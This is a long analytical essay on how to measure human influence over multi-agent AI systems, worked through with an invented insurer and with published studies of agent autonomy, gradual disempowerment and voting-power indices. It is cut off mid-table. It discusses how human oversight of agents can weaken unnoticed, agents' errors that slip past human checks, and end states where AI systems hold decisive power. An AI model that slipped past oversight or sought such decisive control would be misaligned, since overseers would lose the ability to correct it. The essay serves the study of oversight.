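# Measuring human influence over multi-agent AI systems: participation, veto, appeal, exit and dependence over time

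## What it means for people to influence a population of AI agents

An AI agent is an AI system with tools that let it act, for example by running code, making payments or messaging other agents. A multi-agent system is a set of agents whose actions affect one another, together with the people and rules around them. People normally keep final authority over the agents. For example, a manager may switch them off, an employee approves what they propose, and a customer may complain about the result. These rules can stay in force even after the choices people make under them stop affecting what the agents do. Measuring human influence over a multi-agent system means finding out how much those choices still affect what the agents do.

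A person's formal authority is what the rules say they may decide, block or reverse. Their effective influence is how much the outcome would differ if they had chosen otherwise. Counting approvals does not measure effective influence, because it does not show what would have happened if the person had refused. A claims handler who agrees with the agents a thousand times in a row still has full influence if a refusal would have stopped the payment. But if a later step always restores the agents' figure, a colleague who objects every day has no effective influence.

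*When the storm clears, so should the claim queue*, from the insurer Allianz, describes Project Nemo, a system of seven agents that has handled small Australian claims for spoiled food since July 2025. One agent plans, one watches data security, and others check the cover, the weather, signs of fraud and the amount due. The seventh audits the process and writes a summary. A human employee uses the summary to decide on payment, less than five minutes after the customer files the claim. The employee has full formal authority over that decision, but their effective influence depends on whether anything in the summary would ever lead them to decide differently. Allianz's account gives no figure for how often this happens. Allianz's *For People. For Pets. For Trust* describes two further safeguards. Experienced handlers receive every potential rejection, and managers compare the agents' outputs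 with the final outcomes. It also reports that 49.7% of claims in German pet insurance went through with no human step in 2025.

A hypothetical insurer, with invented figures, illustrates the problem. It runs 40 agents, all built on one model, which pass claims from intake to assessment to payment. The agents handle 10,000 claims a month and 8 staff oversee them, so there are 1,250 claims for each staff member. Someone who spends 160 hours a month on oversight alone has under eight minutes per claim.

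### Why a population differs from a single agent

Those eight minutes shrink whenever the insurer adds work, because it adds agents but not staff. Hammond, Chan and colleagues point out in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) that software agents are easy to duplicate, so one expensive training run can supply millions of copies. Tamkin argues in *Measuring and Improving Human Agency in a World of AI Agents* (2024) that a person might follow every individual agent and still lose track of an organisation made of many specialised agents working at once. He suggests testing supervisors while varying the number of agents, their speed and the task.

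Agents also rely on one another's output. Suppose the invented insurer's intake agent records a burst pipe as slow seepage, which the policy excludes. The assessment agent then applies the policy correctly to a false fact, and the employee who opens the file finds nothing wrong with the reasoning. Hammond and colleagues showed how such errors build up by having GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrite 100 news articles in different styles. After each rewrite, the model answered the same factual questions about the article. Its share of correct answers fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite. GPT-3.5 is long outdated, so the figure should not be applied to current models, but whoever sits at the end of a chain still judges material that earlier agents have selected and reworded.

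A second agent would be a good check on the first if the two made different mistakes. Copies of one model tend to make the same ones. Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, had ten copies of a small language model trade on questions with one right and one wrong answer, then computed the correlation ρ between the errors of each pair. For N agents with the same pairwise correlation, the number of independent forecasters to which they are equivalent is

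$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (N-1)\rho}$$

Averaging over more agents cancels the errors peculiar to each agent but not the errors they share. With the measured correlation ρ of 0.70, ten agents are equivalent to 1.38 independent forecasters, and adding more agents cannot raise that number above 1/ρ, or about 1.43. In separate runs with 5 to 40 agents, the correlation was slightly lower, at about 0.64 to 0.68, so the equivalent number was slightly higher, between 1.41 and 1.48. It barely changed as agents were added. Giving the agents distinct roles, such as sceptic or domain expert, lowered the correlation from 0.60 to 0.44. Pairs of agents from different model families had a correlation of 0.40, which makes ten agents equivalent to about 2.2 independent forecasters.

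These results come mostly from models far smaller than frontier models, and from questions built around popular misconceptions, which may inflate the correlation. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) also shows that any finding of "too much" agreement depends on how much agreement one expects from independent models, and on which models and cases one includes. If some claims are harder than others, even unrelated assessors will fail on the same ones. Until someone has measured the correlation on real claims, an auditor of the invented insurer should not assume a ρ of 0.70 or count a second agent's agreement as a second opinion. A shared model does help human influence in one way, because whoever can correct it corrects all 40 agents at once.

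Finally, there may be no single agent that makes the decision. In Project Nemo, one agent confirms that the storm happened, another confirms that the loss is covered, and a third confirms the sum. The payout follows from the combination. *The AI risk repository* (2024), a catalogue of AI risks, describes networks of agents as possibly "individually safe but collectively dangerous". Similarly, a person may have the right to correct each agent but have no point at which to object to the overall result.

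### The gradual disempowerment argument

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extends the worry from single organisations to whole societies. Gradual disempowerment is the loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state through many small delegations to AI. The argument does not depend on AI seeking power or on a sudden jump in capability.

It starts from the premise that these large systems serve people tolerably well today, and gives two reasons why. People steer them on purpose, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. The systems also need people to function, and this second reason matters more than it appears to. In the United States, labour receives about 60% of national output and consumer spending makes up about 70%, so people are on both sides of most transactions. A state that depends on its citizens' taxes has reason to keep them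 educated and reasonably content, whereas states that depend on oil revenue tend to be less responsive to their citizens.

If AI does the work more cheaply, firms and governments that insist on human labour and human review become less competitive than those that do not. As people become less necessary, their deliberate means of steering these institutions also weaken. A strike, for example, has no force if nobody needs the workers. Kulveit and colleagues expect that democratic processes "might persist formally but become less meaningful", with politicians asking AI systems which laws to pass, how to draft them and what existing laws mean.

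The paper argues that when a healthy part of society corrects an unhealthy one, the problem often moves elsewhere. For example, a government that taxes AI profits and pays citizens an income restores their purchasing power, but it also makes them dependent on a state that no longer depends on them. The paper concludes that the loss of human influence could become irreversible and even end in extinction. The extinction claim is the most speculative part of the argument, and we don't have to accept it to ask whether an insurer's staff can still change a decision.

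Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, accept that extensive delegation could erode human agency but insist that delegation alone does not establish permanent disempowerment. People may keep effective decision rights, replacements for the AI, and institutions able to revise the arrangement. This is right, so a count of delegated tasks proves little. An Effective Altruism Forum essay on the *preconditions of gradual disempowerment* objects that the gradual disempowerment argument presupposes that present institutions are aligned well enough with human interests for their corrective feedback to work. If that is inaccurate, everything built on it needs re-examination. Kulveit and colleagues claim only that the systems are "fairly aligned" and concede that outside reference points for measuring this are often missing. This objection is serious for any index that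 scores the present against a supposedly healthy past. It is less serious for effective influence, which compares the outcome of one choice with the outcome of another and so doesn't need that baseline.

The paper also proposes things to track:

- For the economy, it suggests AI's share of output as a category separate from labour and capital, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems primarily make, the scale of unsupervised AI spending, and the distribution of wealth between AI-heavy and human-centred industries.
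- For culture, it suggests the proportion of widely consumed content that people rather than AI systems create, the prevalence and depth of relationships between people and AI, changes in how culture is passed on, and tests of how well AI systems can move people emotionally, write persuasively or invent ideologies.
- For politics, it suggests the complexity of legislation (as a stand-in for whether people can understand it), the role of AI in legal processes, policy and security forces, and how far traditional democratic mechanisms still affect outcomes.

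Only the last of these comes close to measuring effective influence. Most of the others measure how much AI systems do, or how well they do it. One company may leave 90% of its decisions to agents, under instructions that its board revises every month with visible results. Another may leave agents only 10% of its decisions, but those may determine the rest. The proposed count of corporate decisions would make the first company look far worse, even though its people have more influence over what happens.

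### Augmentation or displacement

Kulveit and colleagues listed this difficulty first among their open research questions, asking how to distinguish AI that usefully augments people's abilities from AI that displaces their influence. They did not answer the question. More than a year later, *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) still listed it as a research priority and called for a formal framework to define gradual disempowerment, even for the narrower case of military systems. Moon and Boudreaux (2026), in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, also note that no widely accepted metrics exist.

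It is hard to tell whether people influence AI agents' decisions because someone who changes those decisions can look the same from outside as someone who only approves them. Two claims handlers at a hypothetical insurer might each close 60 claims a day with the agents' help. The first uses the time saved to investigate doubtful cases, and the payout changes when her view does. The second reads and confirms each recommendation, but the payout would be the same without him. Speed, cost and customer satisfaction could be identical for both handlers.

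Human-AI teams may also displace people before autonomous agents do. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, distinguishes situational disempowerment, which arises in a person's dealings with an assistant, from the structural and more permanent kind that Kulveit and colleagues describe. The study argues that people will probably compete with human-AI teams before they compete with AI alone. If those teams outcompete people because they are faster, even though their work departs systematically from what people would have valued, situational disempowerment could contribute to the structural kind. This is a contention about the future, but it is a good reason to measure influence in workplaces that still employ many people.

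### Five things to measure

No single number captures every difference between the two handlers, but five quantities together come closer. Participation, veto, appeal and exit can each exist on paper but not in practice, while dependence can exist without being documented. The examples in the table are invented and all concern the fictional insurer.

| Quantity | Meaning | On paper | In fact |
|---|---|---|---|
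| Participation | A person's presence at some point in a decision, whether or not it changes the outcome | An employee signs every rejection | The rejection letter goes out before the employee signs |
| Veto | The power to block a proposed action or halt agents that are already acting | Any employee may stop a payment within an hour | The money leaves the account within seconds |
| Appeal | A request by an affected person to have a decision reviewed and corrected | A claimant may ask for a second assessment | A copy of the same model reads the same file and repeats the error |
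| Exit | Ceasing to use or be subject to the agents, and doing without them or turning to an alternative | A policyholder may cancel and go elsewhere | Every other insurer in the region assesses claims with the same model |
| Dependence | How much worse people would do at their own goals if the agents were withdrawn | An emergency plan has staff process claims by hand | Nobody on the staff has assessed a claim unaided for two years |

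Some research supports the exit example. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) draws on earlier work suggesting that when many decision-makers adopt the same underlying model, or models trained on the same data, the same people are more likely to be rejected everywhere. A right to leave is of little use to someone whom every alternative will reject for the same reason.

Unlike participation, veto, appeal and exit, dependence weakens people's influence as it increases, and it is not granted by rules. It usually grows unnoticed. Tamkin asked how easily people could take back control if they had to, and named skill decay and lock-in to particular tools as things that could be measured. People can depend on a tool without being displaced by it, just as someone who cannot read without glasses still chooses the book. Dependence threatens influence when people hesitate to use a veto or leave because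 they could not cope with the consequences.

### Whose influence

Saying that "humans" control a system doesn't specify which humans. At least four groups matter, and one person can belong to several. Operators deploy the agents, set their instructions and can stop them. At the invented insurer, the operators are the managers and, within limits the managers set, the 8 staff. Users give the agents tasks or information, as a policyholder does when filing a claim. Affected people are subject to the agents' decisions, whether or not they ever dealt with the agents. The public is everyone with a stake in how such systems behave, and it acts through elections, regulators and courts.

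One of these groups can gain influence while another loses it. Suppose the managers change one line in the instructions that all 40 agents share, and the agents begin to demand receipts for every item. Thousands of claims a month now come out differently, so the managers' effective influence is very large. The 8 staff, who see only finished files, may have lost some influence in the same week. A policyholder who dislikes the change can leave when the policy expires. The neighbour whose ceiling collapsed because of that policyholder's burst pipe did not choose the insurer and has no contract to cancel, but must still wait for the same agents to assess the damage. If the regulator receives only average processing times, the change may look like an improvement, because incomplete claims are quick to reject.

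Hammond and colleagues call the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts its "principal". In this case, the agents did exactly what their principal instructed. Obedience to a principal is therefore weak evidence about anyone else's influence, so an auditor has to measure each group's influence separately.

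## Recording where people take part in decisions

To measure each group's influence, an auditor first needs a record of where people take part in decisions. People who have no part in a decision, or in the rules behind it, cannot affect it, although taking part does not prove influence. The auditor produces the record in four steps: drawing the boundary of the system, mapping which agents can affect which, listing the decisions, and logging who took part in each one.

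### The boundary and the map

Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) consulted online marketplaces, insurers and financial firms for *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government. Most had several agents but had not designed any coordination between them. The agents could still affect one another by accident through shared documents, calendars and codebases. Reid and colleagues therefore count any channel through which one agent affects another as a link, including a file that one writes and another reads.

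A list of the company's AI projects would leave out such links. It is safer to start from an outcome, such as a rejected claim, and work backwards through everyone and everything that contributed to it. At the invented insurer, this might lead to a repair firm whose agent sends cost estimates. The insurer cannot log what happens inside the repair firm, but the auditor should still put the firm's agent on the map and mark its decisions as unknown.

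Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, gives a rule for drawing the map. Let W(U) be the files and other resources that agent U can write to, and R(V) those that agent V can read. An arrow runs from U to V if

$$W(U) \cap R(V) \neq \varnothing$$

which means that V can read at least one thing that U can write. If two agents can message each other, arrows run both ways, because an agent that receives a task can influence the sender through what it returns. Parisel's purpose is security, so he keeps only the arrows above a chosen risk threshold. An auditor of human influence should start with all of them, since a harmless-looking note in a file can settle a claim.

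The map should also include people. An arrow runs from a manager to every agent whose instructions the manager can edit, and from an agent to every employee who reads its output. The arrows show only possible influence, so an employee who has the right to edit a file has an arrow even if they never open it. Missing arrows are often more informative. If no path leads from the complaints desk to the assessment agent, complaints cannot change how the agent assesses the next claim unless someone goes outside the mapped channels.

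### What counts as one decision

An auditor can count tool calls, tasks or decisions about people. A tool call is one use of a tool by an agent, such as opening a file or sending an email. A task is everything the agent does in response to one request. A decision about a person is an outcome that affects them, such as a rejected claim, and it may take many tasks.

The share of decisions that people take part in can vary greatly depending on what we count as a decision. Suppose the invented insurer's staff see 2,000 of the 10,000 monthly claims before the decision takes effect. These are the harder claims and take 60 tool calls each, while the other 8,000 take 15 each, for a total of 240,000 tool calls a month. If we count decisions about claimants, people take part in 20%. If we count tool calls, the share is 50% when we include every call in a claim that somebody saw, and 0.8% when we include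 only the single call per claim that an employee approved.

For an insurer, the decision about a person is the right main unit, because it is what the claimant experiences. Tool calls help show where in the process an employee took part. They are a poor basis for comparisons over time, because the human share falls whenever agents exchange more messages with each other, even if people decide as much as before. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) suggests that agents could come to interact more with each other than with people.

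Some decisions also govern many others. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. A model listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each one to the user or the agent. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions (what to do) but only 20% of the execution decisions (how to do it). A single figure for "human decisions" would not have shown this difference.

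The log therefore needs separate entries for standing instructions. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) found that software developers begin overseeing agents while configuring them and planning the work. One practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described setting limits in advance on which directories and commands the agent could use. A count of approvals would not include this early oversight, or the insurance manager's one-line instruction to demand receipts, which changed thousands of claims.

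### What to write down

For each decision, the log should record who proposed it, who saw it before it took effect, who changed it, and who could have reversed it and until when. These entries are invented:

| Decision | Proposed by | Seen in time by | Changed by | Reversible by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay $400 for spoiled food | Assessment agent | Nobody | Nobody | Any employee, for a few seconds until the money leaves |
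| Reject $9,000 for a burst pipe | Assessment agent, relying on the intake agent's record | One employee, who read the summary | Nobody | A senior handler, until the letter goes out that evening |
| Pay $6,200 for a damaged roof | Assessment agent, which proposed $4,800 | One employee, who read the whole file | The same employee | A senior handler, until the next payment run |
| Demand receipts for every item | A manager | Two other managers | Nobody | Any of the three, but only for future claims |

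An employee who signs after the rejection letter has gone out does not count as having seen the decision in time. The log should also note what the employee saw, since a summary may omit the mistake.

The log must also distinguish people from agents that act on their behalf. *SARC* (2026), a framework for governing AI agents, would record the chain from the original requester to the last agent, along with the agent that planned the action, the agent that carried it out, the tool, the authority for the action and the rules that the system checked. Without this chain, an entry under an employee's name may only mean that an agent used the employee's account. *Auditable Agents* (2026) adds that a human override needs provenance, a record of where it came from. The log should also separate actions that a person approved from those that the system let through automatically.

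The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* defines five roles that a user can take: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. These roles could be used to code how a person took part. However, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) tried them in a pilot survey, described in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, and participants found them difficult and slow to interpret. It is probably better to have trained coders assign the roles afterwards than to ask busy claims staff to do so.

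### Weighting the decisions

Let s be 1 if someone saw decision i in time and 0 if nobody did, and let w be the weight of that decision. The weighted participation rate is then

$$P_w = \frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

If every claim has a weight of 1, the insurer's rate is 2,000 out of 10,000, or 20%, which is the chance that an employee looks at a randomly chosen claim. Now suppose the claims are worth $20 million in total and the ones that staff see are worth $11 million. Weighted by money, the rate is 55%, which is the share of the total claim value that staff see. The weighted rate is higher because the average claim that staff see is worth $5,500 and the average unseen claim is worth $1,125, so the unweighted rate is more relevant to a policyholder with a small claim.

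Weights based on money should use the amount claimed. If they use the amount paid, rejected claims get zero weight, although these are the decisions most likely to hurt someone. Even the amount claimed is a poor measure of harm, because $900 for a new fridge matters much more to a household without savings. No natural scale exists for harm, so the auditor should choose one before seeing the results and always publish the unweighted rate beside the weighted one.

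A decision also deserves more weight if it can't be undone. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends human approval for every irreversible action, including deleting files, sending emails and making purchases. Auditors can apply this most simply by calculating a separate participation rate for irreversible decisions.

In the invented example, staff change 60 of the 2,000 claims they see, which is 3% of those claims and 0.6% of all claims. Neither percentage measures effective influence. Staff may change few claims because the agents are usually right, or because staff miss the agents' mistakes. A seeded test, which hides known errors among ordinary cases, can help distinguish between these explanations. The auditor should also check how many of the 60 changes affected the payout and whether a later step undid any of them.

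### Anthropic's study of agents in use

The largest published attempt to measure human participation in agents' work is Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026). It draws on two sources because neither was sufficient alone. The first, Anthropic's public API, through which customers connect their own software to its Claude models, covers thousands of customers. However, Anthropic could not reliably link one request to the next, so it analysed 998,481 tool calls in isolation. Anthropic could follow whole sessions in the second source, Claude Code, but that is a single product used overwhelmingly for programming.

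In the API data, 73% of tool calls appeared to have a human in the loop in some way, 80% came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 0.8% appeared irreversible. The last figure is hard to interpret because tool calls differ in importance. An insurer's agents might make 100 calls to process a claim, and the only irreversible one, sending the rejection letter, would matter most to the claimant.

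Humans were involved in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and 67% on complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows, and that complex tasks may come disproportionately from experienced users, who allow agents more independence.

The Claude Code data support the point about experience. Among users with fewer than 50 sessions, about 20% of sessions ran with full auto-approval, meaning that the agent did not have to ask before acting. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Interruptions also rose with experience, from 5% of turns (stretches of work between the agent's starting and stopping) among users with around 10 sessions to about 9% among more experienced users. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, while the 99.9th percentile grew from under 25 minutes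 to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

The agent also stopped by itself. On the most complex tasks, it asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest tasks, and more often than users interrupted it. In 35% of the cases where it stopped, it offered a choice between approaches, and in 11% it asked for approval or confirmation before acting. These pauses let people take part, but the agent decides when they happen. Anthropic warns that it may ask unnecessary questions or fail to stop when it should.

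Anthropic acknowledges several other limits. The study covers one company's models over a few months, and nearly half of the API tool calls came from software engineering. Sampling individual calls gives more weight to agents that make many of them. Some of the riskiest actions were probably security tests rather than real use. Claude Code requires approval by default, so part of the rise in auto-approval may reflect users changing that setting once they know the product.

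### Did oversight weaken or change its form?

Anthropic thinks that experienced users move from approving each action to watching and stepping in, which does not necessarily mean giving up oversight. The figures are also compatible with weaker oversight. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that even experienced users leave more than 90% of turns uninterrupted, but most of those turns may have needed no correction.

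A more serious problem is that the interruption rate leaves out refusals. New users who approve each action can refuse one, so they have less need to interrupt. Suppose, with invented figures, that new users interrupt 5% of turns and refuse an action in another 6%, while experienced users interrupt 9% and refuse an action in another 1%. Experienced users then interrupt almost twice as often as new users, but they object slightly less overall, in 10% of turns rather than 11%. Anthropic's post reports how often users interrupt but not how often they refuse.

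The interruption rate alone also cannot show whether oversight is working, because either a rise or a fall may be a good sign. Among Anthropic's own staff, human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Anthropic treats this fall as good news and the rise among experienced customers as a sign of active monitoring. Both interpretations may be right.

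Not every interruption is a correction. Users' most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or corrections, but 17% interrupted because the agent was slow, hanging or doing too much, and 7% because they already had enough help to continue alone. Counting only interruptions also misses most objections. In *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 coding sessions from developers who had agreed to public logging. Users interrupted 4.5% of turns but pushed back against the agent's output in 45.7%, often by correcting it or reporting a failure. These developers were early adopters, so the rates may not apply elsewhere.

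The evidence for weaker oversight is strongest for actions that leave no visible trace in the result. Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 developers, of whom 57% said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed. But among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action, such as running privileged commands or reading sensitive files, without close review. Developers who allowed agents more autonomy tended to approve more actions without close review, and they did not use more safeguards to compensate. These are self-reports from a sample that does not represent all developers, but they count against the idea that experienced users merely replace one form of care with another.

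To step in when something goes wrong, people also have to notice the problem. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 participants complete programming tasks with an agent that sometimes made errors that the visible checks did not catch. The participants found and fixed 28 of 71 such errors. In 79% of the cases where they failed, they rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5. Participants with better programming skills fixed more errors, but those with more experience of AI agents did not. Although the study is small, this is evidence against assuming that long practice with agents makes people better at judging when to intervene.

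It also shows why activity in a log is poor evidence of attention. Participants who fixed the hidden errors spent about 62% of the task without typing, compared with 43% for those who missed them, and may have been reading during that time. An insurer that ranks its staff by clicks could penalise the ones who check most carefully.

On present evidence, developers' oversight seems to have moved towards results and weakened for the actions that produce them. The following data would test this:

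| Data | If oversight weakened | If it moved to intervening |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals plus interruptions, for the same users on similar tasks | The total falls with experience | The total stays about the same |
| Interruptions in sessions with full auto-approval | No more common than in other sessions | More common than in other sessions |
| Timing of interruptions | Mostly after the damage | Mostly before an irreversible step |
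| Known errors that users catch | The share falls with experience | The share holds steady or rises |

The known errors matter most because total objections could also fall if the agents made fewer mistakes. Following the same users matters because newcomers and veterans may differ in more than experience. A clear answer for programmers would not settle the question for claims handlers. Anthropic notes that software is unusually easy to test before release, and that the shift may be slower or different where checking the work takes as much expertise as doing it.

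### Common errors

Leaving automatic decisions out of the denominator can make human participation look higher than it is. The invented insurer could truthfully report that staff correct 3% of the claims they review, without mentioning the 8,000 that nobody reviews. If it didn't count automatic claims as "assisted decisions", it could even report 100% human participation. Anthropic's finding that users make 70% of planning decisions has a similar limit, because it excludes non-interactive use, which the company calls a substantial share of activity. The denominator should be every outcome in the period, including those that no person touched.

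Anthropic cannot see whether a customer's employees check an agent's work after it leaves the API, so its figures may undercount human participation. An insurer's auditor who reads only the agents' logs would likewise miss an employee who corrects payments in the accounting system. The auditor can find such corrections by sampling final outcomes and using the claim number to trace each one back through every system that handled it.

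Records of where people take part in decisions can leave out sub-agents, which are agents that another agent gives part of its task. Baumann and colleagues found that the main agent delegated at least one task to a sub-agent in 48% of Claude Code sessions. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) explains that even if every agent in a chain has a valid identity, the connection to a person can be lost when agents along the way discard or summarise the task that the person authorised. It cites an industry survey in which only 28% of organisations could trace agents' actions to a human sponsor across all their environments. In a survey of developers by Wu and colleagues, only 20% reported logging or auditing agents' actions.

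Each claim should therefore carry an identifier that every agent passes on. Where the logs don't trace a claim all the way through, the auditor should record "unknown" and report the participation rate as a range. If the logs were incomplete for 1,000 of the insurer's 8,000 apparently unseen claims, its participation rate would be between 20% and 30%.

**Letting the model under study classify its own work.** Claude decided which of Claude's tool calls involved a person. When Anthropic checked by hand, Claude was nearly always right that nobody was involved, but it sometimes found human involvement where there was none. Anthropic therefore treats its estimates as an upper bound. If q is the reported share and f is the fraction of calls without human involvement that the model wrongly labels as having it, the true share is

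$$h = \frac{q - f}{1 - f}$$

assuming that the model makes no errors in the other direction. Anthropic's post gives no value for f. If it were 10%, the reported 73% would correspond to a true share of 70%, and if it were 30%, to about 61%. These corrections cover only what is visible around each tool call, so review elsewhere could still raise the real figure. To estimate f, people who have not seen the model's labels should classify a random sample themselves. They should do this separately for simple and complex cases, since a model that errs more often on complex ones would distort the comparison between them.

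## Calculating who can decide

A participation log records who saw a claim before the decision took effect, but not whose agreement the decision needed. When people and agents decide together under fixed rules, an auditor can work that out from the rules before anyone votes. Moon and Boudreaux's model, published in April 2026 at RAND, an American research institute, applies this kind of calculation to groups that include AI systems.

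### Decisive coalitions

A decisive coalition is a group whose agreement is enough to settle a decision. It is minimal if it needs every member. Suppose the invented insurer pays claims above $5,000 only if the assessment agent and at least one of two senior handlers approve. The agent and either handler form a minimal decisive coalition. All three are also decisive, but not minimal, because either handler could drop out.

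The list for rejections is different. The agent can stop a payment alone by withholding its approval, whereas the handlers can stop it only if both refuse. The auditor should therefore list the groups that can approve and the groups that can reject separately. A list of only the groups that can approve would show that the agent always needs a human partner to approve a payment, but that requirement does not help a claimant whom the agent turns down.

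Moon and Boudreaux propose three metrics. The first is the distribution of decisive coalitions, or which groups can settle which decisions. The second is the size of the minimal coalitions, or how many members have to agree. The third is the composition of those coalitions, or their mix of people and AI systems. In the example, the two minimal coalitions for paying a claim each have two members, one of them human. The minimal coalitions for rejecting a claim are the agent alone and the two handlers together.

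The model also has three routes by which people lose influence, and the metrics respond differently to each:

- Human disenfranchisement means that fewer people decide. If the insurer cuts an all-human panel from five members to three, a majority falls from 3 votes to 2, but the minimal coalitions remain entirely human. Only their size reveals the change.
- AI enfranchisement means that AI systems gain decision-making power, for instance as voting members of the panel. This changes the composition, while the size may stay the same or even grow.
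- AI agenda control means that AI systems shape which options reach the people who decide. If the auditor counts only those who vote, all three metrics can stay exactly as they were.

In the model's end state, a single minimal coalition is decisive for all choices. Every decisive group must then include all of that coalition's members. Each member can block anything, and people outside the coalition cannot change anything, even if they all act together.

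The model draws on social choice theory, the mathematics of group decisions, which contains a famous result of this kind. Kenneth Arrow proved that no procedure can turn individual preferences into one collective ranking while meeting certain conditions on people's autonomy and the rationality of their preferences, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* explains. *Arrow's Theorem, Ultrafilters, and Reverse Mathematics* describes how Kirman and Sondermann analysed the result through decisive coalitions. If a procedure always gives a consistent ranking of three or more options, respects unanimous preferences, and compares any two options only by how the members rank those two, then however we divide the members into two groups, exactly one group is decisive. We can keep dividing the decisive group until a single person is decisive alone.

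Majority voting avoids this outcome because its results are not always consistent. One majority may prefer A to B, another B to C, and a third C to A. However, this inconsistency gives power to whoever chooses which options come to a vote.

A system can reach the end state without AI having taken over. A dictatorship also has a single minimal coalition, as do three business partners who must agree on everything and so each have a veto. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, warns that a perfectly obedient bureaucracy run by AI would let leaders sidestep human checks and balances. Such a leader would no longer need the agreement of officials, and the only minimal coalition left would be entirely human. An auditor who reports how close a system is to the end state should therefore also report who is in the coalition and how many people it leaves out.

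A lopsided panel is also not enough to make the loss irreversible. If agents win every vote on the insurer's claims but the managers can dissolve the panel tomorrow, the agents are not decisive for all choices. In RAND's interview *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux gives three reasons why people might be unable to recover from a true end state. The AI systems would have to agree to give power back, people might have lost the skills to take it, and removing AI from so many institutions would be costly and complex. Only the first reason follows from the coalitions. The other two are empirical claims that need separate tests.

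### Counting swings

A list of coalitions doesn't show how often each member matters. Power indices do this by giving each member a number. Banzhaf (1968), in *One Man, 3.312 Votes*, measured voting power by imagining every possible combination of votes and counting those in which a member could change the result by changing their own vote. Each such case is called a swing. Let sᵢ be the number of groups of other members that lose without member i and win with them. With n members, the two usual versions of the measure are

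$$\beta'_i = \frac{s_i}{2^{\,n-1}} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \beta_i = \frac{s_i}{\sum_j s_j}$$

Two measures describe a member's voting power. The first is the chance that the member's vote changes the outcome if all combinations of the other members' votes are equally likely. The second, the Banzhaf index, is the member's share of all swings, which are the cases where one member's vote changes the outcome. An auditor should report both, because every member's chance of changing the outcome can fall while their shares stay the same.

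Having a vote does not guarantee power. Numbers and Shapes' *Voting power* gives the example of the early European Economic Community, where Luxembourg had 1 vote, West Germany had 4, and a proposal needed 12 to pass. All the other countries had even numbers of votes, so their votes for a proposal always added up to either at least 12 or at most 10, and Luxembourg's vote could never change the result. An employee with a token vote among several AI agents could be in the same position without knowing it.

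Banzhaf used the method to argue that a voter in New York had 3.312 times the power of a voter elsewhere in the country to affect a presidential election. In *Iannucci v. Board of Supervisors*, New York's highest court had already drawn on his earlier work when it required computer analyses of two plans that gave county legislators different numbers of votes. The court considered each legislator's theoretical power and expressly set aside their actual power. Walther's 1970s thesis, *An Analysis of Weighted Voting Systems Using the Banzhaf Value*, confirms that New York's courts accepted the measure.

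The court's distinction applies equally to agents. When calculated from the rules alone, the index measures formal authority better than a headcount does, but it doesn't measure effective influence, which also depends on how the members behave.

The other common index comes from Shapley and Shubik's *A Method for Evaluating the Distribution of Power in a Committee System* (1954). If members join a coalition one at a time, a member's power is the share of all possible orders in which its arrival turns a losing coalition into a winning one. The two indices can differ. In the earlier example, where a payment needs the agent and one of two handlers, the agent has 3 of the 5 swings, so people have 40% of the power on the Banzhaf index. The agent's arrival is decisive in 4 of the 6 possible orders, so people have 33% on the Shapley-Shubik index.

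Banzhaf expected the two methods to give similar results for large numbers of voting units, but *Mathematical Properties of the Banzhaf Power Index* later found striking differences, including in bodies with very many small voters. The Banzhaf index is the more natural choice for measuring human influence because it is based on what would happen if one person voted differently. An auditor should choose the index before calculating the results, since the choice can change people's share of voting power by several percentage points.

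### A panel of people and agents

Suppose the invented insurer sets up a panel of 3 employees and 2 agents to decide its most expensive claims by majority vote. If all five vote independently, a member's vote decides the outcome when exactly two of the other four vote yes, which happens in 6 of the 16 combinations, or 37.5%. Each of these cases is called a swing. Each member has 6 of the panel's 30 swings, or 20% of the voting power, so the three employees together have 60%, the same as their share of the seats.

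If the two agents always vote alike, perhaps because they run on the same model, they form a bloc with a weight of 2. The bloc decides the result whenever one or two of the three employees vote yes, which is 6 of the 8 combinations. An employee decides it in only 2 of 8, when the other two employees vote alike and the agents vote the opposite way. There are now 12 swings, of which the agents have 6 and each employee has 2. People's share of the swings has fallen to 50%, although nobody has changed the rules or the membership.

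The insurer then adds two more agents that vote the same way. The panel now has 7 members and needs 4 votes for a majority, which the agents can supply alone. People hold 43% of the seats but have 0% of the voting power, because their votes cannot change the outcome.

| Panel | Minimal coalitions | Chance that one employee's vote matters | People's share of power |
|---|---|---|---|
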